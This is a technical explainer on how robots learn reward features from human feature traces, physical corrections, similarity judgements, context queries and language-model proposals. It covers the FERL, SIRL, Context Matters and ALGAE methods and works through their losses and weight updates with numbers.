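This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It is the Boltzmann model of choice with only two options. Here the options are states, and a feature takes the place of the reward. The probability depends only on the difference between the two feature values, so adding a constant to every output would not change it.

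The first part of the loss covers the set of ordered pairs, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{ord}}$:

$$L_{\text{ord}}(\psi) = -\sum_{(s,s') \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{ord}}} \log P(s \succ s').$$

Suppose the network assigns 0.8 to the earlier state in a pair and 0.3 to the later one. The predicted probability that the earlier state has the higher value is $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.62 \approx 0.47$. If the two outputs were swapped, the probability would be 0.38 and the loss 0.97. Training reduces the loss by raising the earlier state's output relative to the later state's.

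The second part covers the ties, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{equiv}}$, and penalises a gap in either direction:

$$L_{\text{equiv}}(\psi) = -\sum_{(s,s') \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{equiv}}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big].$$

It is lowest when the network gives both states the same value and so predicts a probability of one half. The table shows both losses for a single pair.

| Gap $\phi_\psi(s) - \phi_\psi(s')$ | $P(s \succ s')$ | Loss if $s$ should be higher | Loss if they should tie |
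|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.10 |

The full loss is $L = L_{\text{ord}} + \lambda L_{\text{equiv}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the ties. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the squared difference between tied values, but this gave worse features.

They trained each network for 100 passes through the data using the Adam optimiser, with batches of 32 pairs, a learning rate of 0.001, and weight decay of 0.001, which discourages large parameters. They tried a few settings but did no extensive tuning. The algorithm rescales the network's output using its largest and smallest values on the training data. This puts different features on a common scale so that their weights are comparable.

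The definition of a trace allows a feature to stay level for part of the way, but the ordered loss always falls as the gap between feature values widens. If the person keeps moving the hand after leaving the 30-centimetre zone around the laptop, training will push apart the learned values of states whose true value is zero, so the person needs to stop in time. Ngui and colleagues added a "no preference" trace for cases where the feature is level. Its loss encourages all the states along the trace to have the same value, and they used it to teach that a closed cup near the laptop is harmless.

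### Balancing pairs and ties

With 4,650 ordered pairs and only 90 ties, training could produce a network that gets the order right within each trace but leaves the starts and ends at different levels across traces. Bobu and colleagues encountered this problem and corrected for it by putting five copies of each tie in the training data, making 450, and then setting $\lambda = 10$. The ties then count as much as 4,500 pairs, nearly matching the 4,650 ordered pairs.

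The match holds only for about ten traces. The number of ordered pairs grows in proportion to the number of traces, $N$, while the number of ties, $N(N-1)$, grows roughly as $N^2$.

| Traces | Ordered pairs | Ties | Ties after copying and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 465 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,860 | 12 | 600 |
| 10 | 4,650 | 90 | 4,500 |
| 20 | 9,300 | 380 | 19,000 |

A single trace has no ties, and with 20 traces the ties outweigh the ordered pairs two to one. Bobu and colleagues report only one value of $\lambda$. If they kept it fixed, experiments that vary the number of traces also vary the balance between the two parts of the loss, and a change in the result could come from the number of traces or from the balance.

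The balance also depends on which version of the formula is in use. In a one-page summary of the method, Bobu and colleagues write both parts as a single loss,

$$L(\psi) = -\sum \big[\,y \log P(s \succ s') + (1-y)\log P(s' \succ s)\,\big],$$

with the label $y$ equal to 1 for an ordered pair and 0.5 for a tie. Each tie then has half the loss that the 2022 formula gives it. Under the 2022 formula, the ties in ten traces count for about twice as much as the table suggests.

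Even so, counting terms overstates the influence of the ties, because their effect fades as the tied values approach each other. Under the 2022 formula, a tie with a gap of 0.1 pulls its values together with a force (the slope of the loss) of about 0.05, while an ordered pair with a gap of 0.5 pushes its values apart with a force of about 0.38. This is a good reason to weight ties heavily, but it doesn't show that the weight should be 10.

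### Traces that start or end partway

For some features, moving steadily from the highest value to the lowest is impractical or impossible, so the person can state where a trace starts and ends within the feature's range. By default, the start value $v_0$ is 1 and the end value $v_n$ is 0. People give these values as percentages, which are easier to specify than decimal fractions.

These numbers change only the ties. Before comparing starts with starts and ends with ends, the algorithm shifts the network's outputs:

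$$\phi'(s_0) = \phi_\psi(s_0) + (1 - v_0)\,\rho, \qquad \phi'(s_n) = \phi_\psi(s_n) - v_n\,\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the difference between the feature's highest and lowest values. Say $\rho$ is 1 and the person starts a trace halfway up, so that $v_0 = 0.5$. If the network currently gives that state 0.7, the shifted value is 1.2. Another trace has an ordinary start, which the network puts at 0.9, and no shift applies to it. The tie loss pulls 1.2 and 0.9 together, which lowers the value of the halfway start. Once the ordinary start reaches 1, the two agree when the halfway start is at 0.5.

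Of the six features that Bobu and colleagues tested, only one required these values. The feature's value was high over either of two objects and somewhat lower between them. The person could start a trace on the line between the objects, move away at right angles to it and label the start. They could also trace along the line itself and give both ends the same label. This second kind of trace fits the method poorly because its ordered pairs still require the start to be higher than the end, which conflicts with the equal labels, and because the true feature dips in the middle instead of falling steadily. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their traces satisfy the assumptions only roughly.

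The start and end values require a few of the numerical judgements that traces were supposed to avoid. Labelling both ends of ten traces takes 20 numbers, compared with 310 for labelling every state.

### What ordering leaves open

Ordered pairs show which of two states has more of a feature, but not how much more. An example that is not from the FERL papers is any feature $\phi$ that runs from 0 to 1. Squaring $\phi$ preserves the order of its values and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so every ordered pair and every default tie that is correct for $\phi$ is also correct for $\phi^2$.

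Suppose the feature is closeness to the laptop and the robot is choosing between two short paths. Path A stays at a moderate distance from the laptop throughout. Path B passes almost directly over the laptop and then moves completely clear of it.

| | Feature values along the path | Total of $\phi$ | Total of $\phi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Path B | 0.9, 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

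The robot is penalized for closeness, so it takes the path with the lower total penalty. It takes path B if it has learned $\phi$ and path A if it has learned $\phi^2$. Changing the weight on the feature can't reverse either choice, since any positive weight scales both totals equally. A person who worries about spills might well prefer A, but no default trace would teach the robot that preference.

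The spacing matters when there is a trade-off, either between a brief close pass and a longer moderate one, as here, or between one feature and another. It doesn't matter if one path has a lower value than another at every step, because that path also has the lower total under $\phi$, $\phi^2$ and any other version that keeps the order.

This is true of comparisons in general. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. Perfectly accurate comparisons reveal only the order of the options. Noisy ones can reveal more if the noise follows the Boltzmann model, because people then make more mistakes when two options are closer in value, so the error rate shows how large the gap is. *Models of human preference for learning reward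 functions* (2022) uses a gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing 10 to show why the order alone can be insufficient. Knowing that a gain is better than no change, and no change is better than a loss, isn't enough to decide whether the gamble is worth taking. Adding up a feature along a path raises the same difficulty, because good states have to be weighed against bad ones.

FERL uses the same formula as the Boltzmann model, but its traces don't reveal the gaps. Recovering gaps from noise requires many judgements of the same pair, as Skalse and colleagues stress. In a trace, each pair occurs once and the algorithm always labels the earlier state as higher, so two states a centimetre apart receive the same label as two states 30 centimetres apart. Whitfill and Slocum make a similar objection to using the formula for chatbot answers. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an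 obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Because the choice rates are almost identical, the model assigns the two improvements equal importance.

More comparisons might not reveal what people value, even if people judged each pair many times. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who attend to some comparisons more than others and fall back on default answers. In that setting, any reward can be made consistent with the observed choice rates by choosing suitable defaults. A larger network or more comparisons would not help without assumptions that separate what people value from how carefully they looked.

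With several traces, even the order is incomplete, because the ties connect only the starts and ends of the traces. A network could output $\phi$ on the left of the laptop and $\phi^2$ on the right and still satisfy every pair and tie. A point fifteen centimetres away would then have a value of 0.5 on the left and 0.25 on the right.

### What has to fix the spacing

Training nevertheless produces one particular spacing, which the person's ordering does not determine. The spacing depends partly on the loss function, which takes different values for networks that order every state correctly. For a trace of four states whose first value is 1 and last is 0, the ordered loss adds up to 2.76 if the middle values are evenly spaced, at 0.67 and 0.33. If they are 1 and 0 instead, so that the feature drops all at once, the loss is only 2.64. Over such a short range the loss is almost a straight line,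 so training lowers it mainly by pushing half of the states to the top and half to the bottom.

The result reverses on a wider scale. With outputs that run from 10 to 0, even spacing gives a loss of 0.11 and a sudden drop gives 1.39. The spacing that minimises the loss depends on how far the network spreads its outputs during training, which is determined by weight decay and the number of training passes, not by what the person meant. The speed of the hand could also matter, because if the robot records states at regular intervals, lingering in one place adds more pairs from there.

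The network's smoothness is probably more important. Small networks tend to change gradually between the points they have learned, so a feature that is high at one end of a trace and low at the other will usually decline fairly evenly in between. Most of the features that Bobu and colleagues tested do decline evenly. Closeness to the laptop falls linearly as the hand moves directly away, and so does height as the hand comes down. The tilt of the cup is one minus a number that the network receives as an input when it trains on the hand's orientation. The learned features were mostly close to the true ones, but the experiments did not include a feature that puts states in the same order but has a strongly curved profile, such as the square of closeness, which would have been a harder test of the spacing.

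Ngui and colleagues report both squared error and rank correlation, which measures only whether two sets of values are in the same order. If a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot that learns $\phi^2$ instead of $\phi$ has a perfect rank correlation of 1 but a mean squared error of 0.033, or a typical error of about 0.18. A high rank correlation therefore does not guarantee that the robot will choose correctly between paths A and B.

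If the default spacing is wrong, the person can correct it with the optional end values. For example, they might guide the hand from directly above the laptop to the point where closeness seems half as bad, and label the end 50%. The tie loss then pulls that state's feature value towards 0.5, which distinguishes $\phi$ from $\phi^2$. Bobu and colleagues distrust judgements like "half as bad", but a trace requires only one.

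Alternatively, the robot can learn the spacing later, when it learns its reward from demonstrations. A weighted sum with one weight per feature is too rigid for this, but the robot could use both $\phi$ and $\phi^2$ as features and learn a weight for each. A person who demonstrates path A when path B is available would then shift weight towards $\phi^2$. Bobu and colleagues note that their method doesn't require a weighted sum, so a small network on top of the features would also work. Each addition makes the reward more flexible, which brings back some of the ambiguity that separate teaching was meant to remove.

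Ngui and colleagues suggest another way to learn how strong a preference is. If a person moves the laptop only as far as needed to make the robot's path acceptable, they stop where the remaining risk no longer justifies the effort of moving it further. This would measure the preference against that effort without asking the person for a number. They propose using such edits to recover feature weights but have not yet tested the idea.

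## Combining taught features into a reward

Traces for the laptop feature teach the robot which states are close to the laptop, but not how much the person minds closeness compared with other things. FERL learns this from a second kind of human input, in one of two ways. In the online version, which Bobu and colleagues published first, the robot starts a task already knowing some features, and the person pushes the arm when it does something wrong. If the known features can't explain the push, the robot stops and asks for traces of a new one. In the offline version, which Bobu and colleagues added in 2022, the person teaches every feature before the robot starts work and then gives a few demonstrations.

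### Setting weights from a few demonstrations

Offline FERL begins with an empty list of features. The person teaches features one at a time, each with its own traces, and then demonstrates the whole task. For rewards with one, two and three features, Bobu and colleagues used as many demonstrations as features, along with up to ten traces per feature.

The weights start at random values. The robot takes the start and goal of each demonstration and plans the best path between them under the current weights. It then totals each feature along the planned paths and along the demonstrations, and updates the weights:

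$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\left(\tilde\Phi - \Phi_{\text{plan}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Phi$ is the average of the demonstrated totals and $\Phi_{\text{plan}}$ is the average of the planned ones. The robot plans again with the new weights and repeats the comparison. Bobu and colleagues ran 50 rounds with a step size $\alpha$ of 1.

Suppose a person is sitting beside the laptop. The arm can go over the laptop, through the gap between the laptop and the person, or around the far side of the laptop, right past the person. The person demonstrates going through the gap. The robot starts with a weight of 0 on closeness to the laptop and 1 on closeness to the person. The last three columns show each path's penalty (its reward with the sign flipped) as the weights change.

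| Path | Laptop total | Person total | Penalty at (0, 1) | Penalty at (4, 0) | Penalty at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 6 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| Through the gap | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Past the person | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

At first, going over the laptop has no penalty, so the robot plans that. Comparing the plan with the demonstration gives

$$\theta = (0, 1) - \big[(2, 1) - (6, 0)\big] = (4, 0).$$

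This overshoots. The robot now ignores the person and plans to go right past them, so the second update is

$$\theta = (4, 0) - \big[(2, 1) - (0, 4)\big] = (2, 3).$$

The gap now has the lowest penalty, so the plan matches the demonstration and the weights stop changing. The robot would choose the gap with any person weight between two thirds and four times the laptop weight, so one demonstration only narrows the trade-off to a range.

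This procedure simplifies maximum-entropy IRL, which would compare the demonstrations with an average over many possible trajectories. Using only the best path is quicker, but the demonstrations then determine only the ratios between the weights, because doubling every weight leaves the best path unchanged. These ratios are enough for the robot to choose a path. The procedure also depends on the planner, which searches for a locally optimal path and may miss a better one. The weights may still be changing when the 50 rounds end, because a planned path rarely has exactly the same totals as a human demonstration.

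### Learning from a push

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat a person's push on a robot arm as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward. They note that robots working next to people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way while the person is pushing and then returns to its planned path, so someone who wanted it to stay away from a laptop would have to push it every time. In their user studies, participants preferred a robot that learned from their pushes.

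A push moves the arm at one moment, but the robot needs a whole path to compare with its plan. It gets one by bending the planned path $\tau$ in the direction of the push:

$$\tau_u = \tau + \mu A^{-1} \tilde u.$$

Here $\tilde u$ contains the push $u$ at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times, $\mu$ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix $A$ spreads the change smoothly along the path. The weight update has the same form as the offline one, with the corrected path in place of the demonstration:

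$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\big(\Phi(\tau_u) - \Phi(\tau)\big).$$

This update is a compromise between explaining the push and keeping the old weights. It maximises

$$-\theta^\top\big(\Phi(\tau_u) - \Phi(\tau)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

The first term grows as the corrected path becomes better than the planned one, and the second penalises large changes to the weights. The step size $\alpha$ therefore controls how much the robot changes the weights after a single push.

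Pushing an arm with seven joints is imprecise, so a sideways push may also lift the hand. A robot that learned from every change might then infer that the person wants the hand higher. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version that updates only the weight of the feature the person most likely meant to correct. FERL adopts this rule and picks the feature whose total changed the most. Someone who wants to correct two features has to push twice, but Bobu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time.

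### Detecting a missing feature

Suppose the robot's only feature is the height of the hand, and the person pushes the arm hard to the side, away from the laptop. The push also lowers the hand slightly. If the robot applied the update, it would conclude that the person wanted the hand lower. But someone who wanted that could have pushed straight down with much less force. FERL treats this extra effort as a sign that a feature is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed this method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

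The robot searches for $u^*$, the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the known features:

$$u^* = \arg\min_v \lVert v\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(\tau_v) = \Phi(\tau_u).$$

Its confidence that the known features explain the push is then

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push (seven for this arm) and $\lambda$ is how much people dislike effort. This is the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann model, which the robot now estimates instead of fixing at 1. Among pushes with the same effect on the features, the model makes less effortful ones more likely, and $\hat\beta$ is the value that makes the observed push most probable.

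In a simplified case with only two directions, sideways and down, and $\lambda = 1$, confidence is one divided by the wasted effort.

| Push (sideways, down) | Smallest push with the same effect on height | Wasted effort | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 4) | (0, 4) | 0.25 | 4 |
| (4, 1) | (0, 1) | 16 | 0.06 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The first push is an efficient way to lower the hand, so height explains it well. The second is not, so its confidence falls below 0.1, FERL's threshold for requesting a new feature. Bobu explains in *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* that if a person's behaviour looks suboptimal under every hypothesis, the robot probably has the wrong representation.

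The third push shows a weakness of the formula. Height explains none of the push, but the push is so gentle that it wastes little effort, so confidence stays above the threshold. The robot then updates its weights as usual, but this has no effect because the height total hasn't changed. The person has to push harder to get a response.

Only relative values of confidence are meaningful, because doubling $\lambda$ halves every estimate. Bobu and colleagues chose the 0.1 threshold without extensive tuning. In 2020, they had calibrated their estimates on pushes from 12 people they had told which feature to correct. Confidence was higher when the robot had that feature. When a push seemed poorly explained, the robot in that work made smaller updates rather than asking for new features. In a further study with 12 participants, the smaller updates reduced the errors caused by a missing feature and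 made no significant difference when the robot had the right one.

Confidence may also be low because the person pushed clumsily or because the Boltzmann model is wrong about how people choose their pushes, and the method can't tell these causes apart from a missing feature. The method can also fail to detect a missing feature. In one test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of the paths also stayed far from a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

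Adding features makes such gaps harder to detect. Each new feature is another condition that $u^*$ has to satisfy, so the smallest matching push cannot get smaller and confidence cannot fall. With seven independent features and seven joints, there would often be no smaller push with the same effect, and almost any push would look well explained. Computing a separate confidence for each feature, as Bobu and colleagues did in 2020, reduces this problem.

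### Adding the feature and reusing the push

When confidence falls below the threshold, the robot pauses and asks for traces. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person knows what to teach because that person has just tried to correct the robot. The robot trains the new feature and adds it to the list with a weight of zero, which initially leaves the reward unchanged. Recording traces moves the arm, so the researchers return it to its last position before teaching began.

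The robot then goes back to the original push, whose effect on the missing feature it can now measure. Suppose the laptop feature totals 6 on the planned path and 2 on the corrected one. With a step size of 0.5, the new weight is

$$\theta_{\text{laptop}} = 0 - 0.5\,(2 - 6) = 2.$$

This gives the planned path a laptop penalty of 12 and the corrected path a penalty of 4. The robot then replans the rest of the movement with the new weight.

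The direction of the push determines the sign of the weight. If the person had pushed the arm towards the laptop and raised the total from 6 to 10, the weight would have been −2 and the robot would have moved towards the laptop. The size of the weight is more arbitrary, because it depends on the step size and on how hard the person pushed. If a weight of 2 is too small compared with the other weights, the new path will still pass too close to the laptop and the person can push again. A second push that reduced the laptop total from 4 to 2 would raise the weight to 3 without more traces.

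### Why features need a common scale

This update depends on the units of each feature. Measuring closeness to the laptop in centimetres instead of metres would make that feature's values 100 times as large. The same push would then change the weight by 100 times as much, and because the robot multiplies the weight by the feature values, the resulting penalty would be 10,000 times as large. Units would also influence which feature appears to have changed the most, and so which weight the robot updates. FERL avoids this by rescaling each learned feature to run from 0 to 1 on its training data. Losey and colleagues also use features between 0 and 1.

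Features on the same scale can contribute very different amounts to a path's total penalty. The hand has some height in nearly every state, but the laptop feature is zero when the hand is more than 30 centimetres from the laptop. If the hand stays at half the maximum height over a path of 60 states, the height feature sums to 30. If ten of those states are near the laptop, with an average closeness of 0.5, the laptop feature sums to 5. With equal weights, height would contribute six times as much to the penalty.

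The scale also depends on the traces. If the person starts every height trace halfway up the arm's reach, the robot treats that height as the maximum, and the feature may exceed 1 when the arm goes higher.

### How errors in a feature reach the reward

Suppose the robot learns $\hat\phi_i(s) = \phi_i(s) + e_i(s)$, where $e_i(s)$ is the error in feature $i$. Even with perfect weights, the error in the reward is

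$$\hat r(s) - r(s) = -\sum_i \theta_i\, e_i(s).$$

An error of 0.1 in a feature with a weight of 10 changes the reward by 1 in the state where the error occurs. Errors in different features add up unless they cancel.

Adjusting the weights can compensate for some errors. If a learned feature is half its true value everywhere, doubling its weight fixes the problem. If the learned laptop feature also depends on height, a lower weight on the height feature can offset it. Adding a constant to a feature doesn't affect the choice between paths with the same number of states, because it changes their penalties equally. But adjusting the weights can't fix a laptop feature that has high values on the wrong side of the table, unless another feature has a matching error.

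Errors can also lead the robot to learn the wrong weight. In the earlier example, the laptop total fell from 6 to 2. If a flawed feature gave the corrected path a total of 5, the new weight would be 0.5 instead of 2. If it gave a total of 7, the weight would be −0.5, and the robot would seek states where the flawed feature is high. Where the feature is accurate, the robot would move closer to the laptop.

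Combining several flawed features is therefore riskier than adding one to a set of good ones. When non-experts taught features in simulation, adding one learned feature still helped in the online experiments, but a reward built entirely from such features did not reliably outperform ME-IRL.

### When to reject a new feature

FERL keeps every feature it learns, good or bad. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot needs a way to reject bad ones, and suggest two approaches for future work.

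One option is to check whether the expanded feature set explains the person's input, using the same confidence estimate as before. Checking only the push that prompted the teaching is a weak test, because adding a feature cannot lower confidence. In the two-direction example, the push (4, 1) had a confidence of 0.06. Adding almost any feature that responds to sideways movement would leave no smaller push with the same effect, which would raise confidence to its maximum. Even an untrained network with random outputs could pass. Checking the feature against later pushes in other situations would be more informative because, as Bobu and colleagues note, a wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain varied input. The robot would then have to use the feature provisionally until the person had given enough corrections.

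The other suggestion is to show the person the feature, or examples of the behaviour it produces, and let them decide. The user study gives some reason to think people can judge this. Participants who taught better-than-average features in all three tasks were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results. But the study had only 12 participants, all with technical backgrounds. Some features are also harder to display than others. A coloured map of the table works well for closeness to the laptop, but not for a feature that depends on both the position and the tilt of the hand. The arm's movements might be easier to interpret, but a few of them cover only a small part of the state space.

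In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) point out that the robot's low confidence may come from an existing feature that doesn't work in a new setting, rather than a missing one. If someone moves the laptop and the learned feature still peaks at the old location, FERL would respond to a push by asking for another laptop feature. Repeating this would keep enlarging the feature set and increase the risk of spurious correlations.

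They solve this by first checking whether an existing feature would explain the push if it had moved with the object. They tested this on a simulated arm with features for a laptop and a vase. After they moved the laptop, both features were zero on the planned and corrected paths near its new location, so neither could explain the push. The robot then shifted both paths back to where the laptop had been during training. There, the laptop feature totaled 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature totaled zero on both. The robot therefore attributed the push to the laptop feature and moved that feature to the new location without asking for more traces.

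This works for features that are correct but in the wrong place. Lourenço and colleagues leave to future work the features that the robot learned incorrectly from too little data.

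## The case for similarity judgements, context questions and language

Feature traces work only if a person can name a feature, isolate it and steer the robot along it. Some researchers agree that features need their own input but would collect it differently, by asking people which movements are alike or how the situation changes a feature's importance, or by using a language model to infer the features from what people say and do. Bobu, the first author of both FERL papers, also co-wrote most of this work.

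The studies that introduced these methods compared each kind of input with raw states, general preferences or other uses of language. None used feature traces as a baseline, so any ranking against FERL has to be indirect.

### Asking which movements are alike

People can't always break down what they care about into concepts they can teach one at a time. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. Suppose A and B both stay low and far from the laptop but take very different routes, while C follows almost the same route as A but passes over the laptop. Someone who cares about the laptop will pair A with B, even though A and C look more alike. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both these similarity queries and feature traces as ways to learn a representation. Unlike a trace, which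 teaches one named feature, a similarity query covers all the features at once without naming them.

From the answers, a network learns an embedding $\phi(\tau)$, which in the experiments is a list of six numbers describing a whole trajectory. The distance between two trajectories is $d(\tau, \tau') = \lVert \phi(\tau) - \phi(\tau') \rVert^2$. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the loss is

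$$L = \max\{d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha,\ 0\} + \max\{d(A,B) - d(B,C) + \alpha,\ 0\}.$$

The loss reaches zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by a margin of at least $\alpha$. Suppose the margin is 1 and the current distances are 2 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 4 between B and C. The loss is then $2.5 + 0$, and training reduces it by moving A towards B and away from C.

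The loss depends only on distances, so rotating the whole embedding doesn't change it. None of the six numbers has to correspond to the laptop, and a person can't inspect or correct one of them as they could a FERL feature. To learn a reward, the robot asks the person to choose between pairs of trajectories and trains another network on top of the embedding.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a small grid and on a simulated arm whose trajectories had 2,037 input numbers each. Simulated people judged similarity by four features that also appear in the FERL experiments: height above the table, tilt of the cup, and closeness to a laptop and to a person. The comparison included four other kinds of representation:

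- an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input
- a network trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards
- a network trained on the preferences of one simulated person who weighs all features equally
- an untrained network with random parameters.

The preference-trained networks were trained on as many answers as SIRL. With 1,000 answers, SIRL's embedding predicted the true features best and led to the most accurate rewards on both the grid and the arm. With only 100 answers, SIRL's rewards for the arm were no better than random.

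The untrained network often did better than the ones trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suspect that those networks learned spurious correlations from the preferences, which are harder to recover from than random parameters. The result supports the premise, shared by SIRL and FERL, that input meant to teach a whole reward is a poor way to teach features.

A thousand answers is a lot for four features, given that FERL used at most ten traces for each feature. But answering a query takes only a click, which is easier than guiding a robot arm to give a trace. Each answer also carries less information, because it picks one of three options, whereas a typical trace puts 31 states in order.

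The answers can also come from several people. In a user study, ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about trajectories that differed in height and closeness to the laptop. The embedding trained on the pooled answers was about twice as predictive of the true features as an untrained network. It also improved the rewards, though much less than in simulation. The rewards were almost as good for a participant whose similarity answers were left out of the training data.

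However, the researchers had described both features to the participants beforehand, which they acknowledge almost "engineered" the participants' representation. The study therefore can't show whether similarity judgements reveal features that people can't name, which is the main reason to prefer these judgements to traces.

SIRL depends on which trajectories appear together and how the screen shows them, though not on how someone moves the arm. Some participants judged similarity differently from different camera angles. Others struggled to trade off the two features. Suppose trajectory B differs from A only in height, and C differs from A only in closeness to the laptop. Whether A belongs with B or with C depends on which feature matters more to the person, which the robot was supposed to learn later from preferences. The simulated people didn't have this difficulty because they all used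 the same distance formula.

### Asking how context changes a feature

Avoiding the laptop only when the cup has something in it requires a feature that combines how close the cup is to the laptop with how full it is. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) learn such features in *Context Matters* by asking people about one feature at a time.

The robot starts with a base feature $\phi_i(s)$, such as distance from the laptop, scaled from 0 to 1. It then learns a calibrated feature $\phi'_i(\phi_i(s), s)$, which is high when the robot respects the base feature well enough for the current context. The table gives the true calibrated feature values that the researchers defined for a cup near a laptop.

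| Cup | Distance 0 (over the laptop) | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.9 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half full | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

The person teaches this by comparing two states and saying in which one the robot better respects the distance from the laptop, or that the two are equal. Training uses the same pairwise loss as FERL. The person can call two states with an empty cup equal even if the cup is directly over the laptop in one of them, which teaches the network that distance doesn't matter when the cup is empty.

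The tests used simulated users and three tasks: carrying a block, a cup and a utensil. The state had 23 numbers: 12 for the position and orientation of the hand, nine for the positions of a laptop, a stove and a person, and two for context, such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of the cup. The method had to learn which inputs were the context. The alternatives learned a shared representation from general preferences under 1, 10, 25 or 50 different rewards.

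When context affected all three features of a task, each method learned its representation from 300 answers. It then learned ten new rewards, each from a few preferences. The table shows how often the learned rewards ranked the better of two states higher after five preferences.

| Task | Calibrated features | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% |

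The lead grew to as much as 14.9 percentage points when context affected only one feature. The method had an extra advantage in those tests because the researchers assumed users could identify the affected feature and spent all 100 initial questions on it. The true rewards also had the form the method assumes, a weighted sum of calibrated features.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needed a tenth as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy. This figure counts only the queries for each new reward, not the ones used to learn the features. If a new reward took 5 queries instead of 50, for example, the total including the 300 used to learn the features would be 305 instead of 350, or 13% fewer. For ten rewards, the total would be 350 instead of 800. The method is therefore most useful for someone who wants the robot to do many tasks.

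Its results depend on which pairs of states the person sees. With randomly chosen pairs, the learned features still treated distance as important when the stove was off or the cup was empty. In the simulations, the cup's fullness could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so an exactly empty cup would almost never come up, even though the true feature changes abruptly at that point. The researchers suggest borrowing from feature traces to gather dense data within a single important context, so the two kinds of input might work well together.

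In one study, 12 participants each answered 100 questions about how far a utensil should stay from a person, given its sharpness, and 100 about how far the hand should stay from a stove, given its heat. They then rated the learned features without knowing how many answers had gone into each. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average ratings were 12.3 for the uncalibrated feature, 19.4 with 25 answers, 22.3 with 50 and 22.7 with 100, so most of the improvement came with the first 50. The ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, since there was no ground truth for these personal preferences.

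The participants also disagreed with one another. Six wanted sharper utensils to stay further away and gave no more detail, while the other six described five variations. One of those six wanted a zone of personal space that no utensil would enter, however blunt. Pooling answers from several people, as SIRL does, would obscure these differences.

### Letting a language model name the missing feature

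When FERL can't explain a push, it prompts the person for traces of a new feature. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a method that instead uses a language model to propose the feature.

The robot first plans the best path under its current reward. GPT-4o then receives this path, a human demonstration and a description of the scene, and suggests one feature that could explain the difference between the two paths. In the laptop scene, the planned path passes over the laptop and the demonstration goes around it, so GPT-4o might suggest distance from the laptop. GPT-4o writes code to compute the feature, and maximum-entropy IRL learns new weights. The cycle repeats until the planned path is close enough to the demonstration.

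The demonstration is still ambiguous, but the model chooses the interpretation that makes most sense for someone carrying coffee. Peng and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm by moving the relevant object, such as the laptop, after training. In the table, a score of 1 means the robot chose the best possible path, and 0 means it chose the worst.

| What the person cares about | ALGAE | Language model proposes features and weights | Language model proposes features only | Reward learned from raw states | Random path |
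|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Learning from raw states did about as well as picking a path at random. ALGAE had a large lead for the laptop and smaller ones for height and tilt, though the error margins for height were wide. For distance from the person, it only tied with a language model that was given no demonstrations. The two methods that used only the task description tended to propose many irrelevant features. Seeing the robot's mistake helps to avoid this.

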